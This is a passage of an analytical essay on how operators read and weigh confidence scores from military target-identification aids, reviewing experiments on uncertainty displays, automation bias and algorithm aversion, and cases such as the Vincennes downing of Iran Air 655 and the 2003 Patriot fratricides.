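Even a calibrated score helps little if the operator misreads it. *59 Percent Likely Hostile*, an opinion article in War on the Rocks by military pilot Daniel Eichler and data engineer Ronald Thompson, describes a hypothetical soldier whose pocket-sized drone finds three men a kilometre away. The soldier's tablet shows a 59% chance that they are hostile and three options: investigate further, pass the track to a larger drone, or coordinate a strike.

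Eichler and Thompson expect some soldiers to treat 59% as a coin toss and others to treat it as a near-certainty. They point to the 2016 US presidential election, when many people took a forecast giving Donald Trump a 30% chance to mean he could not win. They also worry that soldiers who don't understand probability will either hand the decision to the software or stop trusting it the first time an unlikely outcome occurs. They argue from experience and analogy and report no experiment with soldiers.

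It is also unclear whether the 59% applies to the group as a whole or to each man separately. If it applies to the group, there is a 41% chance that the group is harmless. If it applies to each man, and the three cases are independent, there is a 93% chance that at least one is hostile but only a 21% chance that all three are. A soldier deciding whether to take cover needs the 93% figure, and a commander considering a strike on the whole group needs the 21% figure.

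Words such as "probably" avoid the false precision of "59" but are vaguer than they seem. *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, a position paper by Marusich, Files and colleagues from the US Army Research Laboratory, cites a review which found that people attach different numbers to the same words and that the numbers also change with context. An official scale helps only if the sender and the reader both know it. If such a scale defined "likely" as 55% to 80%, an operator with a 70% threshold could not know from "likely hostile" whether the threshold had been met. Numbers are more precise, but people find it hard to take in many at once, as someone watching six drones might have to.

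A range can show how much is still unknown. Suppose two tracks each have a 60% chance of being hostile, but the system gives a range of 55% to 65% for one and 20% to 90% for the other. If the operator has to fire or hold fire immediately, the threshold calculation is the same for both, because the expected harm of each choice depends only on the 60%. If the operator has time for another look, that look is more likely to change the decision about the track with the wide range. But people often misread ranges. Marusich and colleagues note that both experts and non-experts misunderstand visual displays of uncertainty.

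A system can also list several possible labels instead of giving one label and a score. Conformal prediction is a family of methods that aim to include the right label in such lists a chosen share of the time. When Argüello Ron and colleagues applied the standard version to their patch classifier, it listed all five possible labels for every patch, which guaranteed that the right one was included but didn't narrow the choice. An adaptive version with a 90% target included the right label 90.7% of the time, in lists that averaged 3.5 labels. But this version adjusts itself using the right label after each prediction, and in combat nobody may be able to supply it.

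Stated uncertainty may plausibly make commanders slower to act, but there is little direct evidence. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argues that training cannot speed up careful reasoning as it can speed up reflexes. This is a reason to expect delay, but the paper does not measure it. Devitt suggests that commanders do this reasoning before an operation, by working through the system's decisions in slowed-down simulations and setting out what the system is allowed to do. They would need skills including probabilistic reasoning and understanding a machine's reports of its own confidence.

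### Tests of uncertainty displays

*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), an early and influential study of confidence displays, examined a neural-network aid that helped pilots detect and handle ice on their aircraft. McGuirl and Sarter reasoned that an operator cannot judge from a system's overall reliability whether to follow its advice in a particular case, so they tested a display that continually updated the aid's confidence and showed how it had changed. Pilots' trust was better calibrated with this display than with information about overall reliability alone.

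This result concerns pilots' reliance on the aid, not any probabilities they might have stated. Detecting ice also differs from detecting an enemy, who can learn which features a classifier uses and disguise them.

Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to whole missions in *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*. They built a simulated surveillance drone that estimates how well it can meet its supervisor's goals, for example in changing winds. They tested the drone's estimates but not how supervisors used them. They cite an earlier study in which similar reports helped people judge which delivery tasks simulated vehicles could complete. Such reports might be most useful to operators with little training. Conlon and colleagues say soldiers need only 10 days of training to operate the small Raven drone.

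*Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) tested displays on 36 active-duty US soldiers, 29 of whom were included in the analysis. In virtual reality, a figure in uniform walked towards the soldier from 50 or 75 metres away, and the soldier had to decide from its camouflage whether it was friendly or enemy. Some figures wore a pure friendly or enemy pattern, and others a blend of the two. The soldiers also had to watch nearby windows for a civilian.

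Each soldier used three displays. The first put a plain box around the figure. The second added a bar above the box, and the bar filled as the estimated threat rose from "100% friendly" to "100% enemy". The third replaced the bar with a row of ten dots, so that a threat of 75% filled eight of them. Both threat displays updated ten times a second and became more accurate as the figure approached. Gardony and colleagues expected both to reduce errors. They expected the dots to work best because people often understand "8 out of 10" better than a percentage.

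They found little evidence that the choice of display affected the overall error rate. The clearest difference appeared among figures in pure camouflage, for which the estimated error rates were as follows:

| Display | Near, called "enemy" | Near, called "friendly" | Far, called "enemy" | Far, called "friendly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain box | 10% | 34% | 18% | 38% |
| Bar | 10% | 27% | 39% | 39% |
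| Ten dots | 5% | 28% | 33% | 37% |

With the plain box, soldiers were wrong less often when they called a figure "enemy" than when they called it "friendly", as expected of people trained to avoid shooting their own side. With the bar or the dots, this caution disappeared for distant figures. Gardony and colleagues take this as a sign that soldiers trust the display more when a target is hard to see. The result is worrying because the estimated rate of calling friendly soldiers "enemy", the error that gets them killed, roughly doubled. The display was also least accurate for distant figures, which is where soldiers may have relied on it most.

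The estimates are imprecise. The plausible range for distant figures called "enemy" is 6% to 34% with the plain box and 20% to 47% with the dots. The range printed for the bar's 39% is 1% to 22%, which must be a mistake. A coding error also distorted the response times for distant figures, so the researchers dropped their analysis of whether the displays slowed soldiers down.

Practice might improve the results. The whole session took about an hour and a half, and Marusich and colleagues warn against mistaking inexperience with a display for an inability to reason about uncertainty. In one experiment they describe, people using displays of uncertain bus arrival times made better decisions as they received feedback. They also cite recent work in which displays of a system's uncertainty made people's decisions more accurate and their confidence better calibrated, but they think it may be too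 soon to say whether such displays are enough to produce calibrated trust.

### A military standard for stating uncertainty

Reed (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification*, proposes that the US military require every piece of information in its digital systems to carry a tag stating how uncertain it is. Software would combine the tags as information moves from sensors to commanders. For a quantity *y* calculated from independent measurements *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, with uncertainties *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on, the usual rule is

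*u*(*y*)² = (∂*y*/∂*x*₁ × *u*₁)² + (∂*y*/∂*x*₂ × *u*₂)² + …

Here ∂*y*/∂*x*₁ is how fast *y* changes as *x*₁ changes. If a missile flies at 200 ± 10 metres per second for 30 ± 1 seconds, the two terms are 300² and 200², and the distance is 6,000 ± 361 metres.

Identifying a target requires probabilities. Reed, an Air Force major, gives the example of a drone filming a possible target, where the sensor may be faulty, someone may have tampered with the video, or the intelligence about where to look may be wrong. If the sensor, the video and the intelligence are each 95% likely to be sound, independently of one another, the probability that all three are sound is only 86%.

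Commanders would set thresholds for these figures in advance. In Reed's example, software that identifies objects in space updates the official catalogue automatically when the confidence score is above 95%. Between 75% and 95%, it searches signals intelligence for a match or prompts a person to check.

The tags would help investigators trace an error to the component that caused it. If they also recorded where information came from, they could show that two reports relied on the same sensor, so that nobody counted the evidence twice. Reed acknowledges that the uncertainty of many inputs is unknown and expensive to measure, that training data never cover every case, and that users may misread the result. In very large systems, the combined uncertainty might become too great to be useful.

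Changing conditions are a more serious problem, because a tag can be wrong in the same way as the score it records. The labels from the Air Force's missile-finding program would have carried a tag of about 90%. The terrain classifier was wrong about 42% of the time, but its average score of 0.98 is above Reed's threshold for automatic action. Operators may be slow to notice such a failure on their own because, according to Marusich and colleagues, people's trust can lag well behind changes in a system's reliability.

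A standard would therefore be more useful if each tag also stated how much of the scene the system had left unlabelled and the conditions under which engineers had checked the score, such as the sensor, viewing angle, terrain and date. The standard should also require units to check a sample of labels locally before they let a score trigger any automatic action.

Ten checks would be enough to expose a failure as large as the Air Force's. A system that is right 25% of the time would get eight or more out of ten right in only about one of every 2,400 sets of ten. A fall from 90% to 80% is much harder to detect, because a system that is right 80% of the time would still get at least nine right in 38% of sets. Detecting that fall with reasonable reliability would take about a hundred checked labels, all collected before conditions changed again.

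## How operators weigh a machine's identification against their own

An operator who knows roughly how reliable a system is must still decide what to do when its identification of a target contradicts their own. An operator who always ignores the machine throws away evidence, as does one who always defers to it when their own observations could add information.

### What an ideal operator would do

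Suppose hostile and harmless tracks are equally common, and an aid labels 90% of each kind correctly. Its label then multiplies the odds by nine in favour of whichever answer it gives. The operator's own look at the track may favour one answer weakly, say by three to one, or strongly, by 20 to one. If the errors of the aid and the operator are independent, Bayes' rule gives the following probabilities that the track is hostile:

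| What the operator sees | Aid labels it hostile | Aid labels it harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Strong signs of a hostile track | 99% | 69% |
| Weak signs of a hostile track | 96% | 25% |
| Weak signs of a harmless track | 75% | 4% |
| Strong signs of a harmless track | 31% | 1% |

The ideal operator accepts the aid's identification when their own evidence against it is weak and overrules it when that evidence is stronger than nine to one. The decision depends on how clear the particular track looks, which can be very different from what the operator's average accuracy would suggest.

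Whether an operator should act on the aid's label also depends on the operator's decision threshold. If the aid labels a track hostile and the operator sees weak signs that it is harmless, the probability of hostility is 75%. An operator who requires a 90% probability before firing should hold fire, even though the aid is probably right.

Researchers use two terms for weighing a machine's advice badly. Automation bias means following the advice when it is wrong, or failing to act because the machine gave no alert. Algorithm aversion means rejecting the advice even though it is right or more reliable than one's own judgment. Both terms need care, because even an ideal operator follows some wrong advice. When the machine mislabels a track and the operator has only weak evidence against the label, accepting the label is still the best choice available. Researchers can therefore show bias only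 by comparing the number of such errors with the number an ideal operator would have made.

### How far people fall short of the ideal

Signal detection theory supplies that comparison. It describes an observer by two quantities: sensitivity, which is how well they can tell the two kinds of object apart, and a cutoff, which is how much evidence they demand before calling something a threat. An ideal operator with an aid uses two cutoffs, a lenient one after an alarm and a strict one after silence. In the notation of the threshold formula, where *F* is the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss, the operator should act when their own evidence favours a threat by a ratio of at least

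(1 − *P*) ÷ *P* × *F* ÷ *M*

Here *P* is the probability of a threat given only what the aid has indicated.

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, measured how close people come to this. Sixty students at Tel Aviv University played factory inspectors. On each trial they saw a rectangle, whose length gave an uncertain clue to whether an item was defective, and a red or green light from a classification system. Forty percent of the items were defective. Students earned one point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting a good item, and lost two for accepting a defective item.

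Each student completed 50 practice trials and 50 scored trials with each of two systems, one right 69% of the time and the other 87%. Douer and Meyer varied how much the lengths of good and defective items overlapped, so that half the students could be right about 69% of the time unaided and the other half could reach 87%.

With the better system, an item had an 82% chance of being defective if the light was red. An ideal inspector would have rejected that item unless the rectangle favoured "good" by more than seven to one, and would have rejected an item with a green light only if the rectangle favoured "defective" by at least seven to one.

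The students with the harder rectangles moved their cutoffs only about half as far as they should have. The ideal inspector in their position would have overruled the better system in fewer than 2% of trials, but the students' cutoffs imply that they overruled it in about 10%. Their performance was equivalent to being right about 84% of the time, and they would have reached 87% by following the lights without looking at the rectangles.

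Students with the easier rectangles benefited more from the same system. Student and system together reached the equivalent of 90%, better than either could do alone but below the 93% an ideal inspector would have reached. Across all four pairings of student and system, people's sensitivity was roughly 10% to 15% below the best possible.

Douer and Meyer also calculated how much the person contributed. Their measure is the share of the uncertainty about a person's choices that remains once the system's output is known:

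responsibility = H(*X* | *Y*) ÷ H(*X*)

*H* is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, *X* is the person's choice, and *Y* is the system's output. The result is 0 for someone who always obeys the system and 1 for someone who ignores it. For students with the harder rectangles and the better system, the ideal value was 12% and the measured value was 46%.

This result is awkward for policies that rely on human judgment as a safeguard. An ideal inspector with those rectangles would have accepted about 93% of the better system's mistakes, because they could rarely tell which of its answers were wrong. An operator who is much less accurate than the machine does best by approving nearly everything, which to an observer looks like pressing a button by reflex. Overruling the machine more often would look more like judgment but produce more errors. Douer and Meyer conclude that putting a person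 in the loop does not ensure that the person contributes anything meaningful.

The students had advantages that military operators lack. They learned the right answer after every trial, and the systems' accuracy never changed within a block.

### Friend-or-foe aids

Some armies have developed an identification aid for individual soldiers. A device on the rifle sends a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet answers it. The main weakness, as Bryant (2009) points out in *Combat Identification (15au)*, a summary of Canadian defence research, is that a person who returns no answer may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder is not working.

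How strongly a lack of response suggests an enemy therefore depends on how often friends' transponders fail. Suppose a soldier meets only friends and enemies, in equal numbers. If 20% of the friends' transponders fail, a person who doesn't respond has an 83% chance of being an enemy. If 40% fail, the chance is 71%. A soldier who requires a 75% chance before firing, and has no other evidence, should fire in the first case and hold fire in the second.

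Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested whether telling people how reliable an identification aid is helps them do better. They used the shares of enemies and friends that each participant shot to work out how readily that person fired, then compared this with the best possible readiness given the aid's reliability, the mix of targets and the payoffs. Unlike a simple rate of agreement with the aid, this comparison can show whether people rely on it too much or too little.

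According to Bryant, participants estimated the aid's reliability poorly for themselves. Those who believed it was more reliable trusted it more, and those who trusted it more relied on it more, but belief and reliance were not closely related. Once participants knew the true reliability, their trust and reliance became appropriate. A later experiment in the same project found that reliance was more appropriate when the display combined reliability information with the identification than when it showed them separately.

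Telling soldiers how reliable the aid is takes little effort, and the result suggests that much of the misuse occurred because they didn't know the aid's record, not because they couldn't use that information. But someone has to know the aid's reliability, and a system's own estimate of it can be far too high, as happened in the US Air Force's missile-finding program.

Experiments with serving military personnel are smaller. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (2003), a Virginia Tech study, 12 US military police soldiers wore goggles that let through different amounts of light and fired live rounds from M16A2 rifles fitted with an identification system that was either 100% or 60% reliable. Both the system's reliability and the goggles' darkness affected how many friendly targets the soldiers shot, and the effect of each depended on the other.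 Neither had a statistically significant effect on how many enemy targets they missed.

The statistics indicate that the experiment compared three levels of reliability, the third presumably being no aid at all. The strong overall effect (a result this large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times) might come from having an aid, from the aid's accuracy, or from both. With only 12 soldiers, the experiment provides weak evidence that the aid had no effect on missed enemies.

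Wilson, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, tested 22 US Army operators of Gray Eagle and Shadow drones. The operators spent an hour in the Army's simulator searching a busy civilian area for a high-value target. As they searched, a new identification system alerted them to possible enemy armoured vehicles, and they had to confirm or deny each one. The alerts were false 10% of the time for 11 operators and 30% of the time for the other 11.

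The groups showed no difference in trust on two standard questionnaires, but their answers to two individual questions did differ. Operators with the better system agreed more that it analysed problems consistently and that they would believe it over themselves when unsure. Wilson and colleagues recorded how often operators clicked on the system's suggestions but report no result for this, so the experiment shows little about what the operators did.

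An hour may have been too short for the operators to notice the difference. If the system had raised ten alerts, for example, they would have seen an average of one false alert in one group and three in the other, and chance could easily hide such a gap. The pandemic also kept the number of participants below the planned 34.

Wilson and colleagues report that the gap in trust was widest among the most tired operators, who had typically been on duty for more than 12 hours. This suggests that fatigue makes people more sensitive to a system's errors, contrary to the common expectation that tired people rely on machines. However, the groups were small, with 22 people divided into six, so this is better treated as a hypothesis.

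### False alarms and misses

False alarms make an alert less informative, and misses make silence less informative. Researchers call acting on an alert "compliance" and taking no action during silence "reliance", a narrower sense of that word than usual. Douer and Meyer describe the two as somewhat independent, so an operator may rush to check every alert and still distrust the system when it is silent.

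In the quiet sector described earlier, where 1% of tracks are hostile, the classifier misses 5% of hostile tracks and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, so 32% of its flags are right. Doubling its false-alarm rate to 4% would lower that figure to 19%, whereas doubling its miss rate to 10% would lower it only to 31%. The higher miss rate would also raise the chance that an unflagged track is hostile, but only from 0.05% to 0.10%. A well-informed operator should therefore lose confidence in a flag much faster when false alarms increase than when misses do, although each extra miss may be far more deadly than an extra false alarm.

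Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*, studied how people respond to an aid's misses and false alarms. They asked 140 students and online workers to click on every tank in pictures of grassland, where the aid floated a tank icon above some objects. In one group, the aid's only errors were misses, which left some tanks unmarked. In the other, its only errors were false alarms, which put icons over houses. The share of correct markings ranged from 25% to 100%.

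The aid's misses did little harm because people searched for longer and found the unmarked tanks themselves. False alarms made people search for less time, overlook more tanks and click on more houses. Even fairly few false alarms made people miss more tanks than they did with no aid. People whose aid gave false alarms were more than four times as likely to miss a tank, and twice as likely to click on something harmless, as people whose aid missed tanks. The harm was greatest for distant objects, whose icons were hardest to check.

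In this study, people accepted more of the wrong icons as false alarms increased, contrary to the usual prediction of a "cry wolf" effect, in which people start to ignore an aid that gives too many false alarms. Monfort and colleagues suggest that the clutter overwhelmed them and they stopped trying. The two groups reported similar trust in their aids, so a commander could have learned little about which group was performing badly by asking how much they trusted the system.

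The two groups faced different base rates as well as different kinds of error, which complicates the comparison. In the false-alarm group, houses replaced tanks as reliability fell. At 25% reliability, that group searched for nine tanks among 27 wrongly marked houses, while the other group searched for 36 tanks, nine of them marked. Participants in both groups also had less reason than soldiers to keep trying, and they were not under fire.

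Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether false alarms or misses do more harm. Monfort and colleagues cite one group of researchers who argued that false alarms are worse because they are intrusive, others who found the two errors about equally harmful, and a few who found that people trusted a system prone to false alarms more than one prone to misses. They also cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which an aid's unreliability affected performance only on difficult tasks. The effect of an error probably depends on how easily the operator can check it. A person can dismiss an icon over a nearby house at a glance, but checking a false alert from one of six drones may mean looking away from the other five.

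### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues compared cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with civilians of a similar age and education. In May 2025, they invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course to take a survey. The 236 who completed it earned a small amount of course credit.

The civilians came from an earlier experiment with the same task, which Horowitz and Kahn published in 2024 as *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. In 2022, they surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Japan, China and Russia. They found that susceptibility to automation bias varied with people's background in AI, and likened the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate what they know. For the comparison with the cadets, Kahn and colleagues kept the 702 respondents who were 25 or younger and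 had attended university.

Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They practiced on five aircraft with feedback and no time limit, then judged ten more with seven or ten seconds for each. The first five of these ten were easier. In the last five, one feature could be completely hidden, which made it impossible to be sure of the answer.

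After each first answer, participants usually received a recommendation and could change their answer. The recommendation came from "an AI algorithm" or "a human analyst", described either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues randomised the type of adviser, its description and whether the advice was right. Of the nine conditions, four included right advice, four included wrong advice and one included none. About half of the advice was therefore wrong, and the advisers described as well tested were no more accurate than the others.

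The main results come from the easier aircraft on which participants had AI advice:

| | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed their answer to match wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not change their answer when the advice was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Adjusted estimate of following wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Plausible range of the adjusted estimate | 4.4% to 12.1% | 15.0% to 21.3% |

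Kahn and colleagues call the second row automation bias and the third algorithm aversion. They conclude that the cadets showed less than half as much automation bias as the public but about as much algorithm aversion.

The percentages in the second and third rows appear to be shares of all trials with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. With 236 cadets, five easy aircraft each, and an AI adviser in four of the nine conditions, there would be about 524 such trials, close to the 516 reported. Only about half of these trials had wrong advice, so the share of wrong advice that the cadets accepted was about twice the reported 3.9%. The adjusted estimates of 8.3% and 18.2% are better to quote because they use only trials with wrong advice. They also account for age, sex, practice accuracy, background in AI, attitudes to AI, and repeated answers from the same person.

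A more serious problem is that the figures for algorithm aversion seem to include trials in which the cadet and the AI gave the same answer. If the AI's advice was right in about 258 of the cadets' 516 trials, then the cadets kept their first answer in 229 of those, or 89%. They are very unlikely to have rejected that many correct recommendations, so in many of these trials they must have given the right answer before the AI did.

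A rough correction assumes that people's first answers were right as often as during practice, which was 77% of the time for cadets and 52% for the public. It implies that when right advice contradicted their first answer, cadets rejected it about half the time and the public about 80% of the time. If the advice was right in 53% of trials instead of 50%, the figures would be about 30% and 70%. These estimates are too unstable to establish how averse either group was, but they show that the groups could differ greatly despite their nearly equal rates of 44.4% and 45.1%.

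The same correction strengthens the finding on automation bias, because wrong advice could mislead only people whose first answer was right. Based on the practice figures, cadets switched to the wrong answer in about 10% of those cases and the public in about 35%.

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Among matched members of the public, the rates were 11.7% and 11.4%. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to either group. The exact rates are uncertain because the paper's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high as those in its text, but the description clearly affected cadets more than the public.

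In the full sample of 9,000, however, people did switch more often when the adviser was described as well tested. The young, university-educated subset did not, which may have to do with how carefully they read the instructions, so the contrast isn't necessarily between soldiers and civilians.

### Were the cadets "better calibrated"?

Kahn and colleagues describe the cadets as better calibrated in their trust. Because the cadets gave no probabilities, this claim can only be about how much they relied on the advisers, not how well calibrated their probability judgments were.

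Several results support it. The difference in following wrong advice remains after the statistical adjustment, and the cadets paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. Their attitudes toward AI were also more discriminating than the public's. More of them found AI exciting, but more also worried about its dangers. On balance, the cadets disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public agreed.

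But the experiment could not test calibrated trust, because its advisers were all equally reliable. They were right half the time on a question with two answers, so their advice carried no information. Someone who ignored every recommendation would have relied on the advisers as much as their accuracy warranted, and would have scored zero for automation bias and the maximum for algorithm aversion. The cadets responded sensibly to the label given what they had been told, but following the "well-tested" advisers more often did not make them more accurate.

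The difference in skill is another possible explanation. Suppose everybody believed the AI was right about 70% of the time. A cadet who is right 77% of the time should usually keep their own answer when the two disagree, whereas a civilian who is right 52% of the time is close to guessing and should usually switch. The two groups would then behave differently while following the same ideal rule.

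The regression adjusts for practice accuracy, but five practice aircraft are too few to measure skill well. If every cadet had the same 77% chance of identifying each aircraft, luck alone would give their practice scores a standard deviation of about 19 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was 23 points. Most of the variation among cadets could therefore be luck, and adjusting for such noisy scores will remove only part of the effect of skill.

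Inattention could also explain much of the public's pattern of results. Someone clicking at random would score about 50% during practice, change answers often and ignore the adviser's description. The cadets had reason to pay attention, since they were earning course credit from their own instructors and knew they might one day have to identify real aircraft.

The surveys' different dates also complicate the comparison between the cadets and the public, though less than the difference in skill does. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys. Kahn and colleagues argue that identifying an aircraft by its wings does not depend on knowledge of technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. The first point is sound, but it concerns people's ability to do the task, not their willingness to follow an AI's advice. They themselves attribute some of the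 cadets' greater familiarity with AI to the later date. The public sample also came from nine countries, and the regression does not adjust for nationality.

Even if the whole difference is real, its cause is unknown. West Point selects its cadets as well as training them, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove that training caused the difference. Once the regression controlled for the other factors, neither background in AI nor attitudes toward it predicted who followed wrong advice. That gives little support to the idea that the cadets' knowledge of AI protected them, although this kind of regression could miss a curved relationship like the one Horowitz and Kahn found.

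The experiment also did not test omission errors, one of the two forms of automation bias, in which people fail to act because a system gave no alert. Participants always gave a first answer and then received advice, so this error could not occur, though it is the one most relevant to someone monitoring six drones. Answering first may also have made participants less likely to defer to the advice, since an operator who sees the machine's label at the same moment as the target has no earlier answer to keep.

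Operators may over-rely on a good system more after long experience with it than they do in a short survey. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera reporting that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A cadet who resists an unfamiliar adviser for 12 minutes might behave differently after six months with a system that has been right 98% of the time. Some of that change would be reasonable, since a better record deserves more weight.

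Researchers could test this directly by asking participants for a probability before and after the advice, using advisers whose stated reliability was true. Suppose friendly and enemy aircraft are equally common, and a cadet thinks an aircraft is 70% likely to be an enemy. An AI that is right 90% of the time then identifies it as friendly. The cadet's probability of "enemy" should fall to about 21%. A cadet who stayed near 70% would be ignoring the AI, while one who dropped to 10% would be discarding what they had seen themselves.

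## Expectation and time pressure in real engagements

The people in these experiments were in no danger, and nobody had warned them to expect an attack. A crew in combat may have heard such warnings for weeks and may have less than a minute to decide whether the attack has come.

A warning should affect an operator's judgment, because it raises the prior probability of a threat. But the expectation is counted twice if it also leads the operator to misread the display. Suppose an operator who has heard the warnings estimates a 50% chance that an approaching aircraft is hostile. Suppose also that the aircraft is climbing, and that airliners are four times as likely as attackers to be climbing at that point. The probability should then fall to 20%. If the operator misreads the climb as a dive, and a dive is four times as likely from an attacker, the probability rises to 80% instead.

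A short deadline leaves an operator no time to catch this. An operator who needs 20 seconds to check a track can check only three in a minute. If six drones raise alerts at once and the operator has a minute to respond, they will judge the other three largely by expectation. In the tank-search experiment by Monfort and colleagues, people ended their searches early when shown false icons. This is only partial support, because the experiment varied the aid's errors and not the time available.

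Agreement among colleagues is a weak safeguard if they share an expectation. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, some 20 hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement, his machine-gun team confirmed it, and he authorised fire. The shots wounded two Rangers. If the snipers and gunners knew of the intercepts, their reports were not fully independent of that intelligence.

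### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system, which links its radar, computers and weapons, recorded the airliner's flight and the buttons the ship's operators pressed, so investigators could compare the data with what the crew remembered. Their findings are in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

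The crew of USS Vincennes had good reasons to expect an attack. An Iraqi aircraft had hit USS Stark by mistake the year before. In late June, Iran had moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport that military and civilian aircraft shared, and intelligence reports warned of an attack around the 4 July weekend. When the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, the Vincennes was already in a gun battle with Iranian boats. The base rate suggested a civilian aircraft, since the Gulf area had more than 1,000 commercial flights a week. But the airliner left 27 minutes after the nearest scheduled departure, and the standing instructions were to label every track from Iran "unknown, assumed enemy".

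| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported or believed |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 nautical miles away at 900 feet, sending an identification code in Mode III, which any aircraft can use | Unknown, assumed enemy |
| 06:50 | 34 miles away at 6,160 feet, still sending only Mode III | An F-14, after an operator saw a military code |
| 06:51 | 29 miles away at 7,000 feet | An F-14, which the ship would engage at 20 miles unless it turned away; one officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft |
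| 06:53 | 16 miles away at 11,230 feet | An F-14 that was ignoring warnings |
| 06:54 | 12 miles away at 12,370 feet, still climbing | An F-14 descending and gaining speed towards the ship |

The captain turned the firing key five seconds after 06:54. The first missile hit the airliner 38 seconds later, at 13,500 feet.

The F-14 label probably began with a real signal attached to the wrong aircraft. One operator read identification codes on a separate display and had to set by hand the range from which it collected them. He selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas but did not move the range setting for almost 90 seconds, so the display could still pick up codes from the airport. Atmospheric conditions that day could have carried a signal from a military aircraft on the ground there. He saw a code that intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s and announced it to the crew. The main Aegis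 data never contained that code for the airliner.

The false report of a descent is harder to explain. The captain received correct altitudes until the airliner was about 15 miles away, roughly 20 seconds before he decided to fire. Then the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed on the air picture, began reporting that it was descending, though his own console would have shown it climbing. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is convinced of a scenario unconsciously distorts new information to fit it. The investigation also allows for a simpler mistake, that he read out the falling range and others took it for the altitude. Both explanations fit the recording. Even if the second is right, the crew's expectation of an attack could help explain why nobody questioned the report.

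The captain's main adviser on air threats could have checked the altitude on the console in front of him. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". The ship's large screens showed the position and speed of each track but could not show its altitude in real time, so the captain relied on what he heard.

He had little time for anything else. The airliner was in the air for only about seven minutes. The captain knew of it as a possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds, and he had less than a minute to make his final decision. He was also directing the fight against the boats while one of his guns was jammed and the ship was turning hard at 30 knots, which threw equipment around the control room. The crew struggled even with the firing procedure. One operator pressed the button requesting radar guidance more than 20 times because a colleague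 had not completed the steps to authorise it.

Senior officers disagreed about whether better information would have saved the airliner. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, thought the captain might have held fire if he had relied only on the Aegis data. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the altitude alone would have been decisive. He argued that, without the F-14 label, the aircraft would still have been an unidentified track heading for the ship, and that the captain had to treat it as hostile until proved otherwise.

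Crowe's argument implies a very low threshold for firing. A captain who required only a 20% chance of hostility might have fired even after reading every display correctly. The argument is weaker as a defence of the crew's judgment, because several of the signs they relied on could not reliably distinguish an attacker from an airliner. For example, if every attacker and half of all busy airline pilots fail to answer warnings, silence only doubles the odds of an attack. The "F-14" identification also came from the "military code", so the two amounted to one piece of evidence.

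The captain of a nearby American frigate, USS Sides, judged the same aircraft not to be a threat. He recalled considering its path, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the absence of radar signals from the aircraft, and earlier flights. Two of his crew recalled taking it for an Iranian pilgrimage flight. The comparison with the Vincennes is rough because Sides was about 18 miles to the east and the aircraft was not flying towards her, so her captain had less to fear and probably more attention to spare.

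### Did Aegis identify an airliner?

When the findings leaked in August 1988, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the sailors had misread the radar data. Aegis had not identified the aircraft as an airliner, so the later, stronger claim that the crew ignored such an identification is wrong. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and the ship's radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one.

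A person could have inferred from the Aegis data that the aircraft was probably an airliner. It was climbing steadily inside a civilian air corridor and never sent the military code. An attacker could also have done any of these things, and the crew knew that Iranian fighters sometimes sent no code. The data should still have lowered the probability of an attack, but no display showed that probability or the word "airliner".

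### Patriot batteries in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and a British Tornado, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot system had misclassified friendly aircraft as incoming missiles, in one case as a ballistic missile and in the other as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar.

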